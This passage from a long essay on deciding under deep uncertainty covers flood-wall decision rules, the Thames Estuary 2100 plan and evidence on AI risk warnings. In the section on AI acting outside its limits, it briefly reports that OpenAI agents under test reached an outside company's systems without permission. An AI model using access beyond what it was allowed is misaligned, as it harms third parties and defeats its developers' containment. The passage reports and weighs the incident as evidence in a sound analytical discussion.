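Even when everyone agrees that a hazard exists, its effects may be larger than predicted. The planner then needs to know whether the model's upper bound is a safe basis for deciding how far away to keep people or how strong to make a barrier. None of the three texts in the first table answers this directly. The closest is an annex to the European Commission's guidelines, which suggests that analysts with inadequate data could assume the worst case. The Commission accepts that combining several worst-case assumptions exaggerates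 the risk, but says that doing so gives some assurance that the risk is not underestimated.

Combining cautious assumptions protects only against what is in the model. Suppose the size of a toxic release is the product of three independent factors, each following a normal curve on a logarithmic scale. If an analyst sets each factor at a level it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding, the chance that the real release exceeds the resulting bound is only about 0.2 percent. That figure is of little use if the model leaves out a fourth factor. The planners of Castle Bravo also combined three cautious margins, but they applied all three to the wrong source of fallout.

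An upper bound is more trustworthy if it comes from a constraint that would hold even if the details of the model were wrong. The calculation about igniting the atmosphere used such a constraint when it compared energy gains with energy losses. Independent checks and earlier tests under similar conditions add further support. Without these, a planner can still use the bound if any harm beyond it would be limited and reversible. If the harm would be irreversible, the planner also needs protection that does not depend on the bound, which is only an estimate.

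The versions also differ on who must show that the bound holds. Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof. The Wingspread statement puts it on the proponent of the activity. Taleb and colleagues do the same for systemic dangers and require near-certainty. The European Commission notes that many countries already require companies to prove that drugs, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them, but it prefers to decide case by case rather than make this a general rule.

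Near-certainty is a very demanding standard for a new technology, because the best evidence for a bound often comes from trying it out. Under the Commission's approach, when a product needs prior approval, the authorities may in exceptional cases permit its use for tests before anyone has shown it to be safe. Small tests can support a bound if any harm from them would stay small. They help much less if the danger appears only at full scale, or if a single failure could spread everywhere.

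Putting the burden of proof on the developer also gives the developer control over the evidence. According to the European Environment Agency, the leaded petrol industry had a virtual monopoly on research into its product from 1925 until the 1970s, so regulators depended on its findings. Public money does not always fill the gap. The agency reports that over two decades only about 3 percent of a €28.5 billion EU research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to studying possible hazards. It would be better for the developer to pay for the evidence and for people with no stake in the project to produce or check it, much as Kent proposed for colliders.

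At Bikini, such a rule would have required the task force to show that Bravo's debris would stay in the stratosphere. The task force could not have shown this, because investigators had failed to find about 95 percent of the debris from the Mike test. It would then have had to postpone the shot or move the people of Rongelap first. Moving them would have kept them out of the fallout, though it would not have saved their atoll from contamination. The move would also have been disruptive and, had the model been right, unnecessary, as the evacuation of Ujelang was in 1952.

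## Planning without a trusted forecast

A planner who cannot trust a model's upper bound still has to make a decision. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities, and these rules can lead to different choices even in a small problem. Suppose a coastal city has to pick one of three flood walls without knowing how far the sea will rise. The table gives invented total costs for each wall, including construction, later work and flood damage, in units of £100 million.

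| Option | Small rise | Medium rise | Extreme rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| High wall | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Raisable wall | 5 | 15 | 40 |

The raisable wall is a low wall on stronger foundations, so the city can add height later.

### Three rules and one table

Under maximin, the city compares only the worst outcomes, which are 100 for the low wall, 30 for the high wall and 40 for the raisable wall, so it builds the high wall. If the raisable wall cost 31 after an extreme rise, the city would still build the high wall, even though this would save only 1 after an extreme rise and cost 25 more after a small one. Gardiner's conditions exclude many such cases, because he limits maximin to people who care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum.

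Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice the city could have made for the rise that occurred. The lowest cost is 1 after a small rise, 10 after a medium one and 30 after an extreme one. Subtracting each of these from the costs in its column gives the regrets.

| Option | Small rise | Medium rise | Extreme rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
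| High wall | 29 | 20 | 0 | 29 |
| Raisable wall | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The city builds the raisable wall because it has the smallest maximum regret. In every scenario some other option costs less, but the difference is never large.

One odd weakness of regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the answer. Suppose someone proposes buying higher land and moving the city there. This would cost 40 after a small or medium rise but only 8 after an extreme one, because the spare land would then sell for a high price. With this option added, the largest regret rises to 32 for the raisable wall, stays at 29 for the high wall, and is 39 for the land scheme. The city should now build the high wall, even though neither wall's costs have changed.

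Expected cost needs probabilities. If an adviser gives the small, medium and extreme rises probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the expected costs are

- low wall: 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 8.20;
- high wall: 30;
- raisable wall: 0.70 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.05 × 40 = 9.25.

The low wall is cheapest. If a second adviser says 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, they are

- low wall: 0.65 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.10 × 100 = 13.15;
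- high wall: 30;
- raisable wall: 0.65 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.10 × 40 = 11.00.

If the probability of a medium rise is held at 25 percent, the raisable wall is cheapest when the probability of an extreme rise is between about 6.6 and 64 percent. Above that range, the high wall is cheapest. Advisers who put the probability of an extreme rise at 10 and 50 percent would therefore recommend the same wall, but one who put it at 5 percent would recommend a different wall.

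A common suggestion for a planner who knows nothing is to give every outcome the same probability, but the preferred wall then depends on how the outcomes are listed. With three outcomes at one third each, the expected costs are 37, 30 and 20, and the raisable wall has the lowest. Another planner might divide the small and medium rises into eight grades each and leave the extreme rise as a single outcome. With these 17 equally likely outcomes, the low wall is preferred, because it costs about 11.1 on average and the raisable wall about 11.8.

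### Robust decision making

The switch at 6.6 percent suggests that analysts could start from the options and look for the conditions under which each would fail. Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at the RAND Corporation, works this way. Analysts usually try to agree on a forecast first and then look for the best option.

Planners first list their options, their goals and the quantities they are unsure about, and build a model that connects them. For a flood wall, the uncertain quantities might include how fast the sea rises, how strong storms are and the price of concrete. The planners then test every option against hundreds or thousands of combinations of these quantities, without claiming that any combination is likely. Finally, they use a computer search to find the few conditions shared by the cases where an option fails to meet the goals.

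Suppose the search shows that the raisable wall does well except when an extreme rise comes too fast for the builders to add height. In that future the raisable wall costs 90, while the low wall still costs 100 and the high wall 30. The raisable wall's largest regret is now 60, so the high wall becomes the minimax regret choice.

The planners could next repair the option by completing the designs and securing the materials in advance. This would add 3 to the cost in every future but let the builders finish in time. The revised wall would cost 8, 18 and 43 after the three rises in the table, and also 43 after a fast extreme rise. Its largest regret would be 13, well below the high wall's 29. The planners can then test the revised option again and repair any new failures they find.

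The last step is to compare the trade-offs. The revised raisable wall costs 47 less than the original after a fast extreme rise and 3 more in every other case, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of a fast extreme rise is above 6 percent. The people making the decision can disagree about the exact probability as long as they agree on whether it is above 6 percent.

In a 2018 study, Ryan Sriver, Robert Lempert and colleagues applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles, which had to decide whether to strengthen its facilities against extreme flooding at their next upgrade. The researchers worked out the conditions in which the extra strength would pay for itself, then asked whether the evidence made those conditions likely enough. A full probabilistic analysis led them to similar recommendations, so the method differs less from probabilistic analysis than it may seem. Its main advantage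 is that people who disagree about a forecast can see which of their disagreements affect the choice.

The share of model runs in which an option fails depends on how the analysts chose the runs, so an option that fails in 5 percent of 10,000 runs does not necessarily have a 5 percent chance of failure. A planner who picks the option that succeeds in the most runs is implicitly treating every run as equally likely.

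### Info-gap theory and Sniedovich's criticism

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim proposed another way to measure robustness, which he called info-gap theory and set out in a 2001 book. A planner starts from a best estimate and a requirement, such as a maximum acceptable cost, and asks how wrong the estimate could be before the option fails the requirement. If e is the estimated sea-level rise and u is the true one, the option's robustness is the largest number α for which the option meets the requirement whenever

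|u − e| ≤ α.

The planner prefers the option with the largest robustness, α, which is how far the outcome can exceed the estimate before the option fails. If the estimate is 50 centimetres, a wall that works up to 100 centimetres has a robustness of 50 centimetres. The planner needs no probabilities and does not have to name a worst case, which Ben-Haim considers an advantage over maximin.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has argued since the 2000s that the theory is maximin after all, applied to the neighbourhood of the estimate. His more damaging objection is that under severe uncertainty the estimate may be little better than a guess, and far from the truth. The search moves outwards from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so the planner learns nothing about what happens further out.

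An invented example shows how much this can matter. Plan A is the wall, which works up to 100 centimetres and fails above that. Plan B is a staged scheme that works up to 90 centimetres, fails between 90 and 100 because its second stage is not ready, and then works again up to 300. With an estimate of 50, plan A has a robustness of 50 and plan B has 40, so the planner chooses A. If the sea then rises by 200 centimetres, the city floods, although plan B would have protected it. With an estimate of 150, plan A would have had a robustness of zero and plan B would have had 50.

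Supporters of info-gap theory can answer that α has no upper limit and that a planner can repeat the analysis from several estimates. Leaving α unlimited does not help, because the search still ends at the nearest failure. Repeating the analysis helps, but a planner who uses enough estimates is searching the whole range, as in robust decision making. The theory is reasonable where there is good evidence that the truth lies near the estimate, as with the load on an ordinary bridge, but Sniedovich's criticism is right for results far outside a model's range.

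### Shackle's potential surprise

Each of these methods requires the planner to list the possible futures. An incomplete list is especially awkward when the planner assigns probabilities, because they have to add up to one. In a 1981 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick suggested adding a category for all the scenarios the analyst had not thought of. They acknowledged that this left open what probability to give that category.

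Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that the British economist G. L. S. Shackle had already found a better answer than reserving some probability for unlisted possibilities. People tend to reserve too little. Asked for the chance of being late tomorrow for any reason, they often give a lower figure than the sum of the chances they give to oversleeping, meeting traffic and so on. If the reserve is too small when an unlisted possibility appears, the analyst has to take probability away from the scenarios already on the list, including the most dangerous ones. Having no reserve is worse. Someone who is certain that an urn holds only red and black balls has given yellow a probability of zero, and if she draws a yellow ball, the usual rule for updating probabilities cannot raise that zero. She has to make a new list and start again.

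Shackle replaced probability with potential surprise, which is how surprised a person would be if an outcome happened, given how they see the world now. On a scale of 0 to 10, 0 means the outcome seems perfectly possible and 10 means it seems impossible. Unlike probabilities, the scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. A flood planner might give a small rise in sea level a 0, a medium rise a 1 and an extreme rise a 5. If a glaciologist then describes a way for an ice sheet to collapse faster, the planner can give that outcome a 7 without changing the other scores.

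To choose between options, the planner imagines the possible outcomes of each and scores their potential surprise. For each option, the planner then picks the gain and the loss that most command attention, given their size and potential surprise. In Derbyshire's example, an entrepreneur considers investing $5,000. The most striking loss is $10,000, with a surprise of about 3, and the most striking gain is $25,000, with a surprise of about 4. The entrepreneur compares this pair with the pairs for other investments and chooses the most attractive.

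Derbyshire applies the theory to Britain's response to COVID-19 in early 2020. The government modelled the epidemic before imposing a strict quarantine, and its models underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. He cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, and suggests that focusing on the extremes might have led to an immediate quarantine. That is possible, but he is judging with hindsight. Quarantine also caused a striking loss, a severe fall in economic output, and the theory has no settled way to weigh that against deaths. Derbyshire concedes that Shackle never directly addressed choices with several kinds of outcome, and suggests ranking the criteria by priority and considering them in that order.

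A randomised trial that Derbyshire and colleagues published in 2025 provides better evidence. They asked some participants in a scenario exercise for values that were "extreme, yet still probable" and others for values that would be surprising. The second group gave more extreme answers. This suggests that asking for surprising values is an easy way to improve any planning exercise, including the scenario methods that people now use for AI, although the trial did not directly test Shackle's theory.

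The theory is less convincing as a complete decision rule. The planner looks only at the two most striking outcomes of each option, so a medium rise in the flood table might not affect the choice. Unlike probabilities, the scores cannot be checked against a record of outcomes. An event nobody has imagined also has no known gain or loss, so it cannot be one of the striking outcomes. Shackle's scale makes it easy to add such an event once someone has thought of it, but gives no protection before then. People who use probabilities can also add a new event, by shrinking all the old probabilities in proportion.

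Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in *Severe Uncertainty in Science, Medicine, and Technology*, regret that the theory is largely forgotten. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered it the only fully formalised alternative to probability. Derbyshire wants analysts to use it alongside existing methods of risk analysis.

### Warning signs and trigger points

A planner does not always have to settle the whole plan today. In an adaptive plan, the planner takes a first step now, chooses warning signs to watch, and decides in advance which reading will trigger the next step. That trigger has to come well before the existing defence fails, because the response takes time:

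trigger level = failure level − (rate of change × response time).

Suppose a wall fails once the sea has risen by 60 centimetres, and planning and building a higher one takes 20 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work has to start when the rise reaches 40 centimetres, but at 2 centimetres a year it has to start at 20. If the sea has already risen by 30 centimetres when the rate doubles, the city can no longer replace the wall in time, even though the wall still works.

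The best-known adaptive plan is Thames Estuary 2100, which the Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London from flooding. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in the east of the city, has kept out storm tides since the early 1980s. It works with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments to protect about 1.4 million people. The barrier's builders expected it to last until 2030, but the agency, which runs it, later said it could stay until 2070.

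The plan's central assumption was that the sea would rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100. The planners also used an extreme scenario called H++ to work out what they would do if the rise was much larger. It went beyond the range of the official projections and had no probability assigned to it. In an early version, the highest storm tides rose by 4.2 metres by 2100. Research led by the Met Office, the national weather service, later reduced this to 2.7 metres, but the planners still had to prepare for an increase in storm tides three times as large as the assumed rise in sea level.

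The Thames Estuary planners arranged the work so that they could move to larger defences if the sea rose faster than expected, rather than building for the extreme H++ scenario. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the main barrier after 2070. Three keep the present barrier and improve it in different ways. Each of the other four is a new barrier at one of two sites downstream, with one or two sets of gates. The agency has until 2040 to choose and wants rights to the land for every option in the meantime.

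The walls will also rise in stages. Some of those downstream of the barrier need another 30 to 60 centimetres by 2040 and a further 100 to 150 by 2070. The agency has fixed these heights, and if the projections change, it will change only the deadlines. Current projections don't justify the cost of a barrier with locks for ships and a second set of gates. But the agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses, so each of the simpler designs has to leave room for it.

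### What the Thames reviews found

The Environment Agency checks ten warning signs every five years and updates its plan for the Thames Estuary every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The signs include sea level, river flows and the number of people and buildings on the floodplain. At the first review, the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reported that the sea at Southend had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected. The ten-year review found that the rise had sped up in recent decades and that climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster. Under the higher of the new official scenarios, the sea could rise by up to 1.15 metres by 2100, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021).

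In response, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the choice of barrier from 2050 to 2040 (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). Two of the barrier options had looked best in 2012, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer, so the agency kept all of them open. If it had bought land for only the two favourites, it would have had fewer options to choose from.

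How often the barrier closes is another warning sign. Frequent closures leave engineers too little time for maintenance, so the gates become less reliable. The agency puts the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, according to Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans*. The barrier closed about 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, but this was weak grounds for changing the plan, because one very wet winter is little evidence about the average and most of the closures were for river floods, which are little evidence about sea level. Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* (2014) reports that of the 43 closures up to 18 February, 38 were to control river flooding after heavy rain and only five were against the tide. The agency now plans to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods, and higher upstream walls will let it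 leave the gates open on more high tides.

These measures may come too late for the 2070 date. On 6 August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of the plan's 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) collection. Later that month, according to Greenwich Wire (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that senior officials at the agency had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates close more often than expected. IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* reports that a replacement would cost at least £20 billion. The officials expect about 50 closures a year by 2035, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's account of the *Financial Times* article, *Новую плотину через Темзу придется построить на 20 лет раньше, пишут СМИ* (2026).

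The officials were anonymous, and the agency's published guidance still gives 2070. If they are right, the timetable has a serious problem, because it allows 30 years between choosing a barrier and having it in operation. On that schedule, a barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision in 2030, and one needed by 2050 required a decision in 2020. The agency could still build faster, or repair the old gates to gain time. The trouble came from wear on the gates rather than from the sea, which has behaved much as projected. The ten-year review had already noted that the agency needed to understand better how it would manage closures.

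The upper end of the range of possible sea levels has not come down much. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) describes a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. The study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", which allows for unstable ice sheets, exceeds 15 metres by 2300. Higher walls and a new barrier would not be enough for a rise that large. The plan's regular reviews would give London a good chance of noticing it early, but the city would then need options beyond the seven.

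### Where these methods fail

None of these methods can test a plan against a future that nobody has included. Robust decision making may involve a million runs, but every run uses the same model. A million runs of the early ozone models would not have produced the Antarctic hole. Asking for surprising outcomes and inviting outsiders to attack the plan both lengthen the list of futures, but the list is still finite.

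Monitoring works only if the response is faster than the harm. At 4.5 millimetres a year, the sea rises by about 7 centimetres during 15 years of planning and construction. An epidemic allows far less time, because infections that double every three and a half days grow sixteenfold in the two weeks that Britain's government spent modelling. By the time the figures show that the situation is serious, the response has to be much larger than the one the planner prepared. An accident that is over in a second, such as an explosion, leaves no time for monitoring, so the outcome depends on the precautions already in place.

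Flexibility also costs money. In the flood table, the raisable wall costs 4 or 5 more than the low wall unless the extreme rise occurs. London has to hold land for barriers, most of which it will never build, where demand for land is very high, and the agency has intervened in planning applications close to the existing barrier. An adaptive plan also depends on future officials, who must accept the evidence when a sign reaches its trigger and then find the money. If they never raise the wall, the city will have paid extra for the protection of a low one. IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* puts the cost of the Thames plan at £16 billion and reports that part of the funding is missing.

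### When waiting has value

Sometimes the best first step is to wait. Take the second adviser's probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, and suppose the city could learn the true rise before it built anything. It would build the low wall for a small or medium rise and the high wall for an extreme one, at an expected cost of

0.65 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.10 × 30 = 6.15.

Without that knowledge, the best choice is the raisable wall, which costs 11.00 on average. Waiting would therefore be worth up to 4.85, just as research was worth paying for before the $5 million precaution.

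This sum assumes that the knowledge arrives in time. Suppose that if the rise is extreme, there is only a probability q that the city finds out early enough to build the high wall. Otherwise it suffers the full loss of 100. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.65 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.10 × (30q + 100(1 − q)) = 13.15 − 7q.

Waiting is better than building the raisable wall now only if q is above about 31 percent, or about 74 percent if the city also expects to lose 3 to ordinary floods while it waits. If the warning would certainly come too late, waiting is worse than building.

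The information also has to be able to change the decision. If every plausible finding would lead the city to build the raisable wall, the city has no reason to delay. The Thames planners have a reason to put off choosing a barrier until 2040, because better projections could change which one is best, but this doesn't justify delay in securing the land, since they would need some of it under most of the options.

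Irreversibility can be a reason to delay a project or to start it early. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a project would permanently destroy something, such as a wild valley, the chance of learning more is a reason to hold back. Expensive flood defences are also partly irreversible, because a city that builds a high wall and finds it unnecessary cannot get its money back. This favours waiting or building in stages. But deaths in a flood are irreversible too, which favours building early. When both the cost and the harm are permanent, the planner has to compare how large each is and how soon it would become unavoidable.

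For some dangers, such as nuclear winter and mirror bacteria, we would get decisive evidence only when the harm occurs. Waiting for it has no value, though research on parts of the question is still useful. The Castle Bravo nuclear test was a less extreme case, because postponing it would have given the task force time to investigate the early report of stratospheric fallout.

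## AI warnings that weakened and AI warnings that grew

Researchers can test each new model for evidence that supports or weakens warnings about AI's dangers, without waiting for a disaster. The results go out of date quickly because they apply mainly to the models tested, and companies often replace their best models within months.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, or program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the opening of a news story, it could write the rest. OpenAI feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a small version and held back the largest. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

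Two graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model in August, and no visible wave of fake news followed. This weakened the warning about GPT-2, which had been cautious, concerned a harm far short of catastrophe, and delayed the model by only nine months. Later models write much more convincing text, so the lack of visible harm from GPT-2 is little evidence that they are harmless.

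### AI help for biology novices

Another warning is that a language model might help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI, reports that models have far surpassed people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38 percent on its written biology questions. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AI was also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

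*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested such help in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that modelled the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety filters.

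The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group made more partial progress and was ahead at 21 of 22 tracked steps. In growing cells, 69 percent of its members succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

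Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce the chance by about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

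The trial is weak evidence of safety even for the models it used. With so few successes, it would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, and a 73 percent chance if AI had tripled them.

The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. For most of it, the novices had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND analysed the novices' conversations with the models. The models had frequently given incorrect advice, and models from 2026 do better.

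One explanation for the trial's result was a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. If that had been the only obstacle, better advice would not have helped much. But bad advice was also an obstacle, so newer models might help more. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, however, and good advice does not guarantee a successful experiment.

The trial also differed from real misuse in ways that could make its results understate or overstate the risk. Many of the novices made limited use of AI, and 40 percent of those who had it never showed it a picture of their work. But the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real project.

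### AI and hacking

Estimates of AI's hacking ability have grown. The AI Security Institute gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 each year. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. In May 2026 the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had far exceeded both trends. The institute did not know whether this was a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

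The measure has several weaknesses. Experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other times were estimates. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the new models solved nearly all of those, so the institute could no longer measure the limit of the models' ability. The tasks were also self-contained exercises and covered only some of the skills a real attack needs. But any single model had little effect on the 4.7-month figure, which stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one was left out.

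Other groups found similar rates. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, implied a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research put the doubling time for hacking at 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. All three groups use much the same method and could share its faults, but a fault would have to grow over time to make progress appear to accelerate when it hadn't.

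The institute then spent five months building a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. The institute had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress was still faster than it forecast, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

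The prediction was less wrong than it seems, because the test was easier than planned. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. The network also had no human defenders, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on such attacks, warns that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he adds that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

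Reassuring results can also become outdated quickly. Anyone who tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that AI could not break into the network, but a model released a few months later did so every time. The biology trial's results may be outdated too, because it used models more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

Official warnings had grown in the meantime. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that AI could outpace current security practice within months. By December, separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The attack on the ministry, which pays state benefits, took some of its online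 services down for days. The harm from these attacks was real but limited, and it is unclear how much AI contributed. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI will probably make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

### AI acting outside its limits

Another warning is that AI systems might themselves act against their developers' intentions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test reached an outside company's systems without permission. Garfinkel had noted that researchers relied largely on analogies, and they now had an actual incident to study. The incident strengthened the warning that developers may fail to contain their systems, but it did not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own. A single incident also cannot establish how often such failures happen or how harmful they could become.

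The AI Security Institute's leaders gave a broader warning in a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026. According to the Russian business site Inc., they wrote that companies' use of AI to develop the next generation of AI could greatly speed up progress in 2027, and that they had no reliable evidence that existing safety measures would control more powerful systems. They also admitted that they did not know when or how much progress would speed up, that shortages of computing power or data could slow it, and that many of their figures came from the developers. It is too early to know whether this warning will weaken.

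### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, or standard tests, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters about 10 percent. The institute reported in 2026 that the median expert on a newer panel still seemed to substantially underestimate progress.

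It found the same error among biosecurity experts. Most of them expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a difficult written test until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused pandemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and thought that AI this good would raise it to 1.5 percent. But o3 was one of the models available in the biology trial, and novices with AI completed the central tasks no more often than novices without it. The experts may therefore have overestimated what an untrained person could do with such a model.

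Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 percent of novices with AI and 12 percent of those without it would complete the trial's central tasks. They overestimated both completion rates and the benefit of AI.

METR found a similar error in programming. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent. It increased their time by 19 percent, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

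| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance in the mathematics Olympiad | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | 2025 |
| AI matching a top virology team on a written test | After 2030 | 2025 |
| First model to break into Zero Energy | None released in 2026 | Two released in 2026 |
| Novices with AI who complete the central biology tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
| Effect of AI on experienced developers' time | 24% less | 19% more |

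In these five cases, people underestimated what AI could do alone and expected people using it to do better than they did. Five cases can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of how much a model helps people in practice. They also show that a poor result with human users is weak evidence of what a model can do on its own.

METR's later work has weakened its original finding. In February 2026 it reported a follow-up in which developers from the first study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. Many developers also withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the work on which AI helped most. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but could not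 say by how much. By May 2026 the strongest models were also near or beyond the longest tasks METR could measure reliably.

### The dispute over crying wolf

Critics often accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf. Some mean that people panic over every new technology. The investor Sarah Guo, for example, said in late 2024 that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. Victorian doctors did worry that rail travel caused madness, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents, but neither fear involved a serious argument that humanity might die out.

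James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes a broader version of the argument in the center's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including fears of famine, overpopulation and running out of oil. Like the earlier lists of failed predictions, his list can't show how often such warnings fail, because he chose the cases for having failed.

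One of Lewis's examples is also doubtful. He contrasts a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with COVID-19's toll of 7 million deaths in three years. But that figure includes only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the warning was much closer than he suggests. He also accepts that nuclear weapons posed a real threat to humanity, so at least one fear of this size was well founded.

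It is hard to find a clear case in which AI safety advocates predicted disaster from a particular model that then proved harmless, though other critics say they did this. In 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to surpass people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2043. An open letter that year called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models but gave no date for a catastrophe. The fears about GPT-2 were about fake text and spam rather than disaster.

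The critics have a better case against some of the proposed rules. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, recommended strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations, although companies had already released models above that level without disaster. Recommending a precaution is different from predicting harm, but when someone sets a limit that proves much too low, people have some reason to trust their next one less.

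Advocates who avoid giving dates also give others no way to check their warnings. At least one has accepted a deadline, writing in early 2025 that the accusation would be fair if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years. Until then, as with the warnings about Ukraine, each harmless release counts mainly against people who were confident of disaster, and not at all against those who worried only about later models.

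### Which past cases resemble AI?

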